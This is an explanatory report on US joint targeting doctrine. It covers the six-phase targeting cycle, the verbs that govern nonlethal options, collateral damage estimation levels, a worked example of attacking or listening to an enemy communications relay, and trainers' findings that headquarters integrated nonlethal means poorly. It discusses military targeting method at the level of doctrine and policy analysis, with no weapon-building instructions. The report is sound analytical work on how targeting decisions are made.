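# Nonlethal Capabilities and Multiple Courses of Action in US Joint Targeting Doctrine, and What Targeting Software Does to Them

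## What is joint targeting doctrine, and how binding is it?

Joint doctrine is the official guidance on how forces from different US services operate together. Part of it covers targeting, which means choosing the people, places and things to act against and matching a suitable response to each. Joint doctrine expects targeting staffs to consider nonlethal means, such as jamming a radar or meeting a local leader, alongside bombs and missiles. It also expects planners to work out several courses of action, or broad plans for accomplishing the mission, so that the commander can compare them. Both expectations affect how many options reach the commander. Staffs now do some of this work with software, chiefly the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence, targeting and command, built with the company Palantir. How much the software changes depends partly on what doctrine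 asks of staffs and whether anyone has to follow it.

### Who writes joint doctrine

Joint doctrine is published in numbered manuals called joint publications, each covering one subject. The Council on Foreign Relations' *JP 3-60 Joint Targeting and U.S. Targeted Killings* repeats the Pentagon's definition, under which a joint publication brings together the principles and guidance "agreed to" on its subject. As those words imply, each publication is a negotiated text.

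The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets the rules for negotiating joint doctrine. A directorate of the Joint Staff, the headquarters that serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sponsors each publication, and a lead agent writes it. The lead agent may be a service, a Joint Staff office or a combatant command (a large headquarters that runs US operations in a region or a field such as cyber). The writing team gets 90 days of a nominal 300-day revision. The services, the combatant commands and the National Guard Bureau then send in comments, and a working group settles the text, usually by consensus and otherwise by vote. An organisation that wants to reject a passage outright needs a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian of equal rank, and even then the working group may keep the passage.

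The publications form a hierarchy, with Joint Publication 1 at the top, six "keystone" publications below it, and "core" publications on particular missions below those. Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, is a keystone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, on joint targeting, is a core publication in the operations series.

### Planning and targeting

The two expectations belong to separate processes, planning and targeting. Suppose a commander has to keep a strait open to shipping. The courses of action could include escorting convoys, destroying the missile batteries on the coast, or seizing the coast. Choosing among them is part of planning. If the commander goes after the batteries, the targeting staff considers narrower questions, such as whether to bomb a particular radar, jam it, or break into the network behind it.

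Planning supplies the objectives and desired effects, and targeting supplies the means to achieve them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the analysis of means against targets may also inform the commander's choice of course of action. They warn staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets" or letting the available weapons drive decisions.

A headquarters can do well on one expectation and badly on the other. For example, it could offer the commander three courses of action that all consist of air strikes, or a single plan that uses a wide mix of lethal and nonlethal means.

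### Target, effect, lethal and nonlethal

The targeting publication defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the joint force is considering for possible engagement or other action. The five types are facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and "virtual" targets, which have no physical form. The term is broader than in everyday use. Calling something a target does not commit anyone to attacking it, and the action being considered may be a conversation.

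An effect is a change in the physical or behavioural state of a target, part of it, or the system it belongs to. It may result from an action or another effect, so effects can form chains. If aircraft destroy a communications node, the loss of the node is a direct effect. The enemy's reduced control over its troops is an indirect effect, which is harder to observe.

The glossary of the 2018 edition has no entry for "lethal" or "nonlethal", so readers have to infer their meaning from use. The drafters contrast nonlethal effects with death and physical destruction, and they mostly apply the adjective to the effect rather than the device, usually writing "capabilities that create nonlethal effects". One of their examples shows why. A series of strikes kills many enemy fighters, which is a lethal first-order effect, but the same strikes also dishearten the survivors, a nonlethal second-order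 effect that may lead many of them to surrender. Conversely, a cyber operation that cut the power to a hospital could kill patients. The drafters also write of "lethal or nonlethal means" and, in at least one place, of "nonlethal weapons", so their usage is not strict.

A nonlethal capability is a means of creating an effect without killing or physical destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention meetings with local leaders ("key leader engagement"), civil-military work, information operations, cyberspace operations and the seizure of a threat group's funds. Nonlethal weapons are a much narrower class. They are devices, such as blunt-impact rounds, designed to incapacitate people or stop a vehicle with a low risk of death or lasting injury. A headquarters without any such weapons might still have many nonlethal capabilities.

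Staffs also record targets differently for lethal and nonlethal effects. For a lethal effect, the aimpoint is the place where a weapon should hit. For a precise strike, a certified analyst measures the aimpoint's coordinates in three dimensions. For a nonlethal effect, the staff enters a "nonlethal reference point", which may not correspond to any physical location.

The drafters reprint a case from Afghanistan that shows how the terms are used. In September 2003 a US-led task force was hunting enemy fighters in the Sami Ghar mountains. Its teams put out posters, met local leaders and broadcast radio warnings to keep friendly civilians out of the area. On the night of 16 September an AC-130 gunship attacked, and the task force counted eight enemy dead. Civil-military teams then went in with aid packages, medical help and rebuilding work. The nonlethal measures accompanied a lethal strike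 rather than replacing it. Doctrine's common phrase "lethal and/or nonlethal" covers both arrangements, so a staff can comply with it without ever proposing a nonlethal measure instead of a strike.

### The targeting cycle

The joint targeting cycle has six phases. In phase 1 the joint force commander, who leads forces from more than one service, sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. In phase 2 staffs study the enemy's systems, develop individual targets, check them against the law and the commander's guidance, and rank them by priority. Phase 3 is capabilities analysis, in which staffs weigh the available means, lethal and nonlethal, against each target's vulnerabilities. In phase 4 the commander approves the prioritised list, with or without changes, and planners assign forces to the targets. In phase 5 units plan and carry out their missions. In phase 6 staffs assess the results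 and recommend whether to attack again. The phases can overlap, and the cycle repeats.

Deliberate targeting deals with known targets that staffs plan actions against in advance. Dynamic targeting, which usually takes place within the current 24 hours of operations, deals with targets that staffs identified too late or did not select in time for deliberate targeting.

### How far doctrine binds a commander

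In the preface to the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the guidance "authoritative". Commanders are to follow it except when they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The same clause appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013). Where a joint publication conflicts with a single service's manual, the joint publication normally prevails. The preface still leaves commanders considerable discretion, because they decide which circumstances are exceptional. It also disclaims any intent to restrict how they organise the force and carry out the mission.

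The wording softened further three months after that edition, when a notice in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the public website for doctrine, took effect on 1 January 2019. Under the notice, joint doctrine now "constitutes official advice", and "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". The Director for Joint Force Development, who normally signs joint publications, issued the notice, which provides for the new description to go into their prefaces.

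Under the old clause, a commander needed an exceptional circumstance to leave out a step, at least in principle, whereas the new one requires only the commander's judgment. The word "authoritative" has not quite disappeared, however. The 2025 drafting manual describes a lesser product, the joint doctrine note, as "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine", which implies that a full joint publication is both. The manual is consistent with the new clause if "authoritative" means that a joint publication gives the Pentagon's official view of good practice, which a commander can depart from without disobeying.

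Other rules bind more tightly:

- **The law of war** applies whatever a manual contains. Under the drafting rules, a conflict with US or international law is one of the accepted grounds for a "critical" objection to a draft.
- **Rules of engagement** are orders about when, where and against whom forces may use force. A commander who breaks them has disobeyed an order.
- **Chairman's instructions** set policy and procedure on narrower subjects, such as the standards for developing a target, the no-strike list and the estimation of collateral damage.

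One of the Chairman's instructions requires the decision on a strike to go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President if staffs expect collateral damage to exceed a set threshold. This requirement binds commanders in the field in a way that doctrine does not.

The expectation that staffs consider nonlethal means seems less binding. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) lists five of the Chairman's directives as reading, and judging by their titles, none is about nonlethal means. The instruction on target development does cover aimpoints, and so presumably nonlethal reference points. Still, a staff that skips the nonlethal options is more likely to be departing from doctrine than breaching an instruction.

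The verbs in a joint publication also differ in strength. "Must", "shall" and "will" are directive, "should" recommends and "may" permits. Under the 2018 edition, a target "must comply" with the law of war and the rules of engagement before anyone engages it, but staffs "should" consider every type of engagement, including nonlethal ones, during capabilities analysis.

The word "should" does not necessarily mean that the drafters thought nonlethal means unimportant. The template that the Joint Chiefs of Staff now provide for starting a revision tells writing teams to minimise "must", "shall" and "will". If the drafters of 2018 worked to a similar preference, "should" was the normal verb for staff work and "must" the exception. Even so, nobody can use that sentence to show that a staff had no choice.

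### Which editions are in force

The targeting publication went through editions in 2007, January 2013 and September 2018. A Council on Foreign Relations writer filed a freedom-of-information request for the 2013 edition and waited 154 days for the complete text. The 2018 edition, dated 28 September, was also released under freedom-of-information law. It added a discussion of how to estimate nonlethal effects. The public text of *Joint Planning* is dated 1 December 2020, and *Joint Doctrine Updates*, a Joint Staff column in *Joint Force Quarterly*, listed it as newly revised at about that time.

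It is harder to tell whether these are still the current texts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of 25 March 2025, lists both publications as in force but gives no edition dates. Its link to the planning publication ends in "ch1", which probably means that the Joint Staff has issued a first change to the text. The link to the targeting publication has no such ending, which suggests no numbered change, though a wholly new edition could have the same file name. When the 2018 edition came out, the Joint Staff's schedule called for completing each revision within five years of signature, which would have meant September 2023 at the latest. The public record does not show whether the Joint Staff met that deadline.

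The obstacle is mostly the need for a military access card. Only cardholders can open the site that has the full list of joint publications and the current files. The chart has no links for publications that contain controlled information or have classified appendices. It does have links for both the targeting and the planning publication, so a cardholder can apparently read them without going to the classified network.

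The best public evidence on current practice is the Joint Targeting School syllabus of August 2026. The ten-day course still teaches the same six phases under the same names, and in one exercise students list "asset target interactions", the 2018 edition's term for possible pairings of a means with a target. The syllabus is weaker evidence about wording, because the school does not update every reference. Its reading list gives Joint Publication 1 an old title, although the first volume became *Joint Warfighting* in August 2023. The phases are very likely still current, but the individual verbs are less certain. Any edition signed since 2019 should have a preface that describes doctrine as advice.

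## What must staffs do with nonlethal capabilities when they analyse a target?

Staffs consider nonlethal means for a target mainly during capabilities analysis, phase 3 of the targeting cycle. The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60* has the fullest public description of this phase. The phase does not require staffs to present a nonlethal option to a commander.

### The four steps

The air, land, maritime and special operations components of a joint force, each with its own commander and staff, do most of this work. When the phase starts, the staff usually has an electronic folder on the target. The folder records what the target does for the enemy and lists its critical elements, the parts it cannot work without. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the phase aims to use forces efficiently, with enough force to create the desired effect and as little collateral damage and waste as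 possible.

Staffs begin with target vulnerability analysis, in which they examine the critical elements for every aspect of the target that, if engaged, would make it less able to do its job for the enemy. A radar, for example, might be vulnerable to blast, to noise on its operating frequency and to the loss of its power supply. Intelligence agencies supply much of the underlying analysis, and any gaps lead to new collection requests.

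In the next step, capabilities assignment, a component commander assigns means that could exploit those weak points. Staffs also do the weaponeering here, working out how much of a given lethal or nonlethal means they need for the desired effect. They end up with a list of asset-target interactions, or pairings.

The Joint Targeting School (2017) described the steps of weaponeering in a student guide published the year before the current text. Weaponeers gather data on the target, choose an effect and the probability of damage they want, list the available aircraft, munitions and tactics, evaluate the combinations, and write a recommendation. In an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, a targeting team in the intelligence division normally does this work. Planners make the final choice when they draw up the master air attack plan.

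For bombs and missiles, weaponeers can use models from a Pentagon group that studies the effects of munitions. The models combine the target's size, shape and hardness with details of the attack, such as altitude and dive angle. The results are averages over many repetitions of the same attack, so they do not predict what a single bomb will do.

How to weaponeer nonlethal means is less clear. The student guide has staffs weaponeer all lethal capabilities but only technical nonlethal ones, such as electronic warfare and cyberspace operations. The 2018 edition extends weaponeering to "all capabilities", but its account of the phase does not explain how to calculate, for example, how many meetings with a local leader are required.

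Staffs then assess whether each pairing is feasible. The doctrine gives the example of a weapon that could neutralise a target in a country where US forces have no authority to use lethal force and would not get it. That pairing is unfeasible, but a nonlethal pairing against the same target might pass the assessment, provided that someone listed it during capabilities assignment.

In the last step, the effects estimate, staffs should identify the first-order effect of each feasible pairing and the second-order and higher-order effects that follow from it. Collateral damage counts as a second-order effect. Higher-order effects include diplomatic trouble and the cost of restoring damaged infrastructure after the war. Staffs should also consider how quickly the enemy could repair the target and whether anyone will need it later.

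The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that each of these estimates holds only for particular conditions, and that small changes in those conditions can alter the result. The student guide adds that the estimates cover only first-order, or direct, effects. It also has staffs identify the later effects, presumably by their own reasoning, and sometimes with the help of a red team, a group whose job is to challenge the plan.

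### What the nonlethal clauses require

The instructions on nonlethal means are spread over phases 2 and 3. Four of them matter most:

- During capabilities assignment, staffs "should" consider all types of engagement.
- During weaponeering, planners and weaponeers "should not arbitrarily exclude any capability" that can create the desired effect. The drafters mention the capabilities of other government agencies as an example of what to include.
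- Nonlethal means "should" be part of target development, weaponeering and effects estimates. Staffs should consider them throughout an operation and not only in certain phases or missions.
- When a target is off limits to lethal attack, commanders "may" consider nonlethal means instead, but they "should not" limit nonlethal means to such cases.

All four are recommendations or permissions. They are also hard to check, because even a staff that rejects jamming after ten seconds has considered it. The word "arbitrarily" also leaves staffs discretion, because it only rules out excluding a capability for no reason, and reasons are easy to find. A planner might leave out a cyber operation because approval would take too long, or because nobody on shift knows what the cyber units can do. The passage does not require anyone to write the reason down.

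The difference between lethal and nonlethal options becomes clearer in phase 4, when targeting staffs pass their results to the planners. The planners will normally require several weaponeering solutions for each aimpoint or target, ranked by effectiveness. For every target with a weaponeering solution, the file "must" also include an estimate of the collateral damage from each type of weapon. Staffs "may also" provide the projected effects of nonlethal means. A file that ranks three bombs and mentions no nonlethal means would therefore be acceptable at this point, provided someone had considered the alternatives earlier.

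The student guide has a stronger version of the first instruction, in which staffs "must" account for all types of engagement. It also recommends nonlethal means for targets that are off limits to lethal attack, while the 2018 edition only permits them. At least some targeting officers therefore learned the stronger version. The guide supplements doctrine and has no authority to change it, so this is probably not evidence that the duty used to be stricter.

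Joint doctrine gives several reasons to consider nonlethal means. In disaster relief, deterrence and stability operations, commanders can seldom use lethal force, so nonlethal means are often the main feasible choice. A commander may also want to stop enemy flights from an airfield and later use the airfield. Even carefully applied force can turn the public against an operation. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that badly timed or improper use of nonlethal means can also have harmful consequences, and they recommend that staffs compare the options without a standing preference for nonlethal ones.

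Their warning against merely working through a target list means that staffs should start with the effect the commander needs and then look for ways to achieve it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a commander who wants to hide the movement of forces from an enemy who buys satellite images. Once fighting has begun, aircraft could destroy the ground stations that receive the images. Before then, the United States could persuade the country selling the images to stop, or buy up the images itself. A staff that started with its list of aircraft and munitions would be unlikely to think of either of these options.

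Timing limits what staffs can do with this advice. The U.S. Air Force notes that non-kinetic operations, which include jamming and cyber operations, may need separate approval, which lengthens planning. The student guide advises thinking early about some information capabilities because they take so long to plan, deploy and approve. Staffs that first think of a cyber operation in phase 3 may find that it is no longer feasible. This is a good reason for the instruction to consider nonlethal means during target development as well, before anyone has to choose. Staffs have much less time for any of this when they must engage a target within minutes.

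Specialists in these means may also work separately from those who plan strikes. An air operations centre has a Non-Kinetic Team to bring electronic warfare, cyberspace and information operations into the targeting cycle. Targeteers probably consider these means much more seriously if they talk to that team early.

Much therefore depends on the joint force commander's targeting guidance, which covers the actions that staffs may take against targets and any restrictions on particular capabilities. A commander could order staffs to attach a nonlethal alternative to every nomination, which would make the recommendation a duty in that headquarters. A commander could also make clear that only strikes are of interest, and the staff could still say that it had considered everything.

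### How staffs estimate the consequences

For conventional munitions, staffs use a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation. Trained and certified personnel normally carry it out. The student guide describes five levels:

1. **Initial analysis.** Analysts check what the target does, whether civilians use it too, whether a strike could release something toxic, and which civilian or protected objects lie within the area that the weapon could affect.
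2. **General analysis of precision-guided munitions.** They estimate the risk from guided weapons as a class, while restricting the attacking unit as little as possible.
3. **Weaponeering analysis.** They look for combinations of delivery system, warhead and fuze that would create the desired effect with a low risk to civilians.
4. **Refined analysis.** They finish working out which solutions reduce the risk while still creating the desired effect.
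5. **Casualty analysis.** They estimate civilian casualties, because the earlier levels could not bring the risk down to "low" or because the target belongs to a category that always needs this level. Dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the enemy's forces, are one such category.

With each level, the analysis becomes more detailed, the limits on weapon delivery tighten, and the commander accepts more risk. At the fifth level, the staff expects civilian casualties, and the commander must know this.

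The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the decision to authorise a strike, or to refer it upwards, "will not" rest solely on a numeric process or casualty estimates. "Will" is a directive verb, so this rule is firmer than anything in the nonlethal clauses. A strike is not automatically acceptable if its casualty estimate is low, or ruled out if the estimate is high.

One reason for the rule is that the law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Casualties and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

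Under the corresponding guidance for nonlethal means, which is one sentence long, targeteers "should" describe to the commander the level and extent of collateral risk, "such as diplomatic and public relations consequences". The guidance defines no levels of risk, and its examples concern reputation rather than injury. Yet jamming might block calls for an ambulance, and a power cut might stop a water pump or a hospital ventilator.

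Staffs also judge the effectiveness of lethal and nonlethal capabilities differently. In the student guide, they justify a lethal weapon by its probability of damage and its probability of reaching the target, and a nonlethal means by its "expected effects". The U.S. Air Force has a term that could cover both, "probability of effectiveness", but it also notes that the first effects of non-kinetic operations are often subtle or brief, and that some take months to emerge, if they emerge at all. Effects that are hard to observe make a reliable probability hard to calculate.

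This asymmetry matters because the commander may have to compare a bomb with a 90 percent probability of damage to a jamming mission that the staff describes as likely to disrupt communications. The jamming may be harder to place in a list ranked by effectiveness. But the asymmetry can also favour the nonlethal option, because its harm to civilians never appears as a number. A staff could recommend a power cut that endangers more people than a small bomb would, with no casualty estimate to show it. Software that scores options has the same difficulty, because it needs an estimate to work from.

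The effort staffs put into estimating civilian harm also depends on who is available to do it. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of the civilian presence and more thorough analysis of risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, ProPublica, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, The Intercept, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The programme may not have ended entirely, since a small office for reducing civilian harm still runs training with less money and fewer people, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News,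 2026).

All 153 deaths came from three air strikes in Yemen, and the military counted them without site visits or interviews. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reported that at least 258 civilians may have died in the same campaign. Neither figure shows that the estimates made before the strikes were wrong, because a commander can knowingly accept some expected casualties. But staffs who learn about the results only from a distance have less evidence for improving their next estimate.

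### Intelligence gained and lost

Attacking a target can destroy a source of information. If analysts have been reading an enemy's messages, silencing the transmitter cuts off that intelligence. Targeting staffs weigh the benefit of an attack against this loss, a comparison they call intelligence gain or loss. It is the main way they account for the value of leaving a target alone during the targeting cycle.

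The comparison starts in phase 2 during vetting, when intelligence agencies review the evidence behind a proposed target. The student guide lists the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency as standard participants. Each agency votes on whether the folder describes the target accurately and separately records any concerns about engaging it. A standard request covers no more than 20 targets per command within ten working days.

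Vetting is optional, though the student guide strongly advises against skipping it. Under the 2018 edition, the joint force commander initiates it for targets that the staff might have misidentified or that might also serve civilians, since vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' objections do not restrict the commander's authority to engage a target.

The subject comes up again in phase 4, where the doctrine uses "should", as it does in the nonlethal clauses. Before deciding to engage, the commander should consider the intelligence agencies' concerns, including what they would gain or lose. The agencies should also get another chance to raise their concerns, especially if a long time has passed since the target was validated.

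### An example: a communications relay

Suppose US forces plan to cross a river. The commander wants to keep a nearby enemy brigade from coordinating its response for two days. The brigade passes its orders through a communications relay on the edge of a town. Homes stand close to the relay, the town's telephones depend on it, and the authorities will need it after the war.

In target vulnerability analysis, the staff finds four weak points in the relay. Blast would wreck the antenna and the equipment beneath it. A strong enough signal would drown out the receivers. The relay draws its power from one line, although it may have a generator. Its operators manage it remotely through a computer network.

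In capabilities assignment, the staff match these weak points with four capabilities: a bomb, a jamming aircraft, an operation to cut the power line, and a cyber operation. The weaponeers choose a bomb and fuze that would destroy the equipment with the smallest blast. For the jammer, they work out how much power it needs, how close it must fly and how many aircraft it would take to cover two days.

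Target vulnerability analysis does not produce the fifth option, leaving the relay working in order to listen in. The analysis identifies ways to make the target less useful to the enemy, and listening depends on the relay staying useful to them. Somebody has to add the option separately. The table shows what the staff would find if they did.

| Option | What it depends on | Effect on the brigade | Effect on the town, now and later |
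|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the relay | Authority for a lethal strike; an acceptable risk to the homes | Loses the relay until it finds a replacement | Possible deaths; no telephones; a relay to rebuild after the war |
| Jam the relay | Enough aircraft to stay within range for two days | Loses the relay while the jamming lasts | Telephones, including emergency calls, may fail for two days; the equipment survives |
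| Cut its power | No generator, or one with little fuel | Loses the relay only after any backup runs out | Homes or clinics on the same line lose power; repairs are fairly cheap |
| Cyber operation | Existing access to the network; approval in time | Loses the relay for a period that is hard to predict | The fault may spread through the telephone network; the equipment probably survives |
| Leave it and listen | Analysts who can intercept and understand the messages quickly | Keeps coordinating, but reveals some of its plans | No direct harm; a worse river crossing could cost lives elsewhere |

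The feasibility assessment could remove several rows. If the staff has no access to the relay's network, the cyber operation is unlikely to be ready. If the relay has a generator and three days of fuel, cutting the power achieves nothing in the time available. The staff also has to check whether its own side uses the relay. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the similar example of mobile-phone towers, where disabling the enemy's communications might also disable friendly ones.

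Analysts estimate the bomb's effects most thoroughly. The relay also serves the town, which makes it a dual-use target, so they must continue through to casualty analysis. The jammer gets a paragraph about risk, and whether it mentions ambulances depends on who writes it. Cutting the power falls somewhere in between. If a small explosive cuts the line, a munition physically destroys something, but the main danger comes from the loss of electricity, which a blast estimate would miss.

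On these facts, jamming looks best if enough aircraft are available. It lasts about as long as the commander needs and leaves the relay intact. The case for bombing would be stronger if the commander wanted the relay out of action for months. The brigade's messages might be valuable enough to justify leaving the relay alone, particularly if they reveal where the brigade's reserves are. The staff could also listen until the crossing begins and then start jamming, but they are unlikely to consider that combination unless they list listening and jamming together as options.

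### Does anyone have to consider taking no action?

Capabilities analysis does not require staffs to compare their options with doing nothing. It works by pairing a means with a target, and inaction involves no means. Staffs can still end up with no options, for example if every pairing proves unfeasible, but they get there by eliminating pairings rather than by comparing them with inaction.

The nearest thing to a formal test comes earlier, during validation in phase 2. The U.S. Air Force lists questions for targeteers to ask at that stage, including "What are the consequences of not attacking the target?" Another is whether an attack would interfere with friendly exploitation of the target, which would cover listening to the relay. Targeteers ask these questions before anyone has analysed the means, so they would be comparing inaction with attack in general, not with jamming or a particular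 bomb. The questions are also examples from one service's manual, and the joint description of validation, which concentrates on the commander's guidance and the law, does not include them.

In phase 4, the commander can approve, reject or modify the list of targets. Planners must tell the component commander when they cannot engage a target or create an effect. The component commander may then change the desired effect, look for other means, or accept that the objective will go unmet for that cycle. So doctrine allows inaction, but here it is a response to a shortage of means. The same is largely true of the cut line, the point on the list below which planners expect to run out of aircraft or weapons. Targets below the line may go untouched even though nobody has decided that leaving them alone is better.

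The law of war comes closest to forcing a halt, because it forbids a commander to carry out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. But this test applies to each attack separately, so a strike on the relay could easily pass it and still be a worse choice than listening to it.

At several points between validation and approval, a commander can therefore decide not to act, and the intelligence agencies may argue for inaction. But no step in phases 1 to 4 requires the staff to present inaction alongside the other options, with its own estimate of effects. In the relay example, the commander would probably learn of the option to listen only if the staff had sent the relay for vetting and an agency had raised a concern, or if someone on the staff already knew that analysts were reading the brigade's messages.

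## How well did staffs combine lethal and nonlethal means before the new software?

Staffs did not combine lethal and nonlethal means very well, according to people who trained and observed them. In 2018 the Joint Staff's trainers judged that US headquarters planned strikes competently but lagged in combining them with jamming, cyber operations and messaging. Joint doctrine had instructed staffs to consider nonlethal means since at least 2002. The evidence about practice is thin, consisting of insiders' judgements and a few cases, without figures.

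### What changed between 2002 and 2018

The main instructions on nonlethal means went through four versions:

| Edition | During capabilities analysis | When a target is off limits to lethal attack | Estimating nonlethal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Staffs estimate the effects of "lethal or nonlethal attacks" | Commanders "should" consider nonlethal options | No specific guidance |
| 2007 | Nonlethal means "should be considered"; no arbitrary exclusions | "Should" | Weaponeering defined to cover nonlethal means, but methods lag far behind |
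| 2013 | All types of engagement "must be accounted for" | "Should", but not only then | Weaponeering for some technical means, such as jamming |
| 2018 | Staffs "should" consider all types of engagement | "May", but not only then | Weaponeering for all capabilities; a new discussion of nonlethal effects |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) treats nonlethal means mostly as a fallback. It often mentions lethal and nonlethal means together, but it gives specific advice on when to choose nonlethal ones only for targets that forces could not attack lethally. It also calls estimates of anything beyond the interaction of weapon and target "far too speculative" for quantitative analysis. This caution was reasonable, but it probably put nonlethal means at a disadvantage to bombs, because most of a bomb's intended effect is immediate, whereas the effect of a broadcast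 urging soldiers to surrender depends on what they think and do afterwards.

In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced "weapon-target interaction" with "asset-target interaction", a term that could also cover means other than weapons. They also wanted planners to address all lethal and nonlethal options, including unconventional help from other agencies and allies. But they conceded in an appendix that weaponeering was "far more developed" for conventional operations than for nontraditional methods.

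The 2013 revision changed the doctrine the most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff moved capabilities analysis out of the appendix into the main account of the targeting cycle and divided it into the four steps that the 2018 edition still has. They gave a nonlethal example for every type of target, such as clearing a building of its staff, detaining a person, seizing equipment or revoking an organisation's licence to trade, but still described weaponeering as better developed for munitions.

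The 2013 edition also has the strongest verb of the four, so the "must" in the Joint Targeting School's 2017 student guide repeated the doctrine then in force. The 2018 edition weakened this instruction and the one on targets off limits to lethal attack, perhaps only because of a general preference for softer verbs. Whatever the reason, staffs in 2018 had slightly more freedom not to consider nonlethal means, although there were more kinds to consider than before.

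### What the Joint Staff's trainers saw

The Joint Staff's J7 directorate handles joint training and doctrine. One of its divisions observes joint headquarters and publishes papers on what seems to work. *Targeting: Integration of Lethal and Nonlethal Actions* was its 2016 paper on targeting, and *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* succeeded it in 2018.

Most of the paper is about combining lethal and nonlethal means, although "fires" in its new title sounds like artillery. Joint doctrine defines fires as the use of weapons "or other actions" to create lethal or nonlethal effects. The new title probably reflects a change in terminology more than a loss of importance for nonlethal means. The paper uses "lethal" and "nonlethal" for effects, and "kinetic" and "non-kinetic" for actions. Kinetic actions work through moving bodies or directed energy, as bombs and lasers do. Non-kinetic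 actions include cyber operations and leaflets.

The US invasion of Panama in 1989 illustrates the difference between kinetic means and lethal effects. A task force fired at a point 500 metres from a Panamanian base and used leaflets and loudspeakers to urge the soldiers inside to surrender. The strike was kinetic, but the intended effect was nonlethal. The distinction is also useful in planning, because a planner who knows only that an effect should be nonlethal does not know whether to ask a bomber squadron or a cyber unit for help. Joint doctrine writers had nevertheless removed the terms "kinetic" and "non-kinetic" to avoid confusion, according to Air Force doctrine quoted in *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (Salas, 2017), an article in a multi-service bulletin, but many headquarters went on using them.

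Joint Staff J7 writes that "we lag" in coordinating non-kinetic actions, both among themselves and with strikes, and often with troop movements as well. It adds that combining them often seems "unnatural" to staffs and that leaders have to force it.

They also describe several habits that push staffs towards strikes. Commanders traditionally planned troop movements first and added targeting afterwards, though this had recently improved. Without clear guidance on the desired effects, targeting staffs develop whatever targets they think are important. Many people hear "target" and think of an object to destroy. When one service provides the core of a joint headquarters, its officers sometimes keep their own service's targeting cycle, which can create a bias towards strikes.

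The paper's admission of a lag is fairly strong evidence that the problem was common. It carries a disclaimer that its views are the author's and not official policy, but the directorate released it, and an institution has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own field. The paper does not give the number of headquarters observed or explain how they were judged, so it does not show how common the problem was.

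### The campaign against Islamic State

The paper's most detailed accounts of success come from the US-led task force that fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In 2015 the task force's intelligence directorate asked Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, and other intelligence organisations to analyse three Islamic State "systems" that the commander considered critical. The paper does not name the three, although it mentions elsewhere that the group's funding depended on producing, transporting and selling oil. The analysis took a lot of staff time. The task force then used ground manoeuvre, strikes and non-kinetic means against the critical parts of those systems.

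Several headquarters shared the work, including the air component and Cyber Command. The task force often organised it as a "named operation" and assigned it to a subordinate commander, who gained access to capabilities that belonged to others, such as cyber units. Outside specialists helped to develop courses of action and time the attacks. Central Command's air operations centre also set up a cell to analyse non-kinetic options for the task force. The task force's commander had made informing and influencing people a priority, which reportedly energised the whole effort.

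Joint Staff J7 credits this approach with the rapid defeat of Islamic State in key areas, and reports that combining the means had the greatest effect on the group's systems. The cases can't establish claims this strong, because ground forces, air strikes and cyber operations all hit the same systems over the same period, and the paper has no comparison with an area where staffs used strikes alone. The task force's staff also contributed recommendations to the paper, so the cases are partly a headquarters' account of its own success.

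They are better evidence that staffs could combine lethal and nonlethal means, and that doing so took a commander who asked for it, months or years of pressure on one enemy, and many analysts. They also suggest that staffs should choose means for a whole system at once. Capabilities analysis works on individual targets, but the trainers found that integration worked best against a target system or within a named operation. At that level, a staff might jam one part of the system, bomb another and send messages to the people who run a third.

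### Why nonlethal options came late

Salas, then an Air Force major, describes a typical failure. Analysts work out when an enemy command post must stop functioning for an operation to succeed, and targeting staffs decide to bomb the building. Planners look for another way, such as a network attack, only after further analysis shows that the bomb would endanger something nearby. By then there may be too little time to prepare one, and she says staffs either give up on the target or pursue the alternative too late.

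This is an illustration, not a documented operation, and Salas gives no count of how often it happened. A photo caption in the article makes a similar complaint about the US missile strike on Syria's Shayrat airfield in April 2017, but gives no evidence of what the planners considered. Her explanation is more useful than her examples because it concerns how the staff was organised. In an air operations centre, a strategy division shapes the plan before it reaches the combat plans and combat operations divisions, where most of the non-kinetic specialists sat. They received requests after others had written the concept of operations, and had to fit their capabilities to it.

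Joint headquarters had a similar division. Joint Staff J7 found that the most common arrangement was a fires section and a separate information operations section. Cyber specialists often worked under the communications directorate, because much of their job was protecting the network. Separate working groups for target development, communication and information operations all fed a joint targeting working group, which prepared recommendations for the board that advised the commander.

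A nonlethal option could get lost at any of these points. The joint working group too often rehearsed for the board instead of combining options, and some participants ignored the section that was supposed to lead. Unless the staff took a further step to reconcile the proposals, the commander might receive several lists that were each good but did not form one plan.

Some headquarters put one officer over both sections, and the trainers thought this improved integration. They also recommended that senior staff meet before the commander's board, but warned that each new meeting added work. Trying to coordinate every action from the top could also paralyse the units below.

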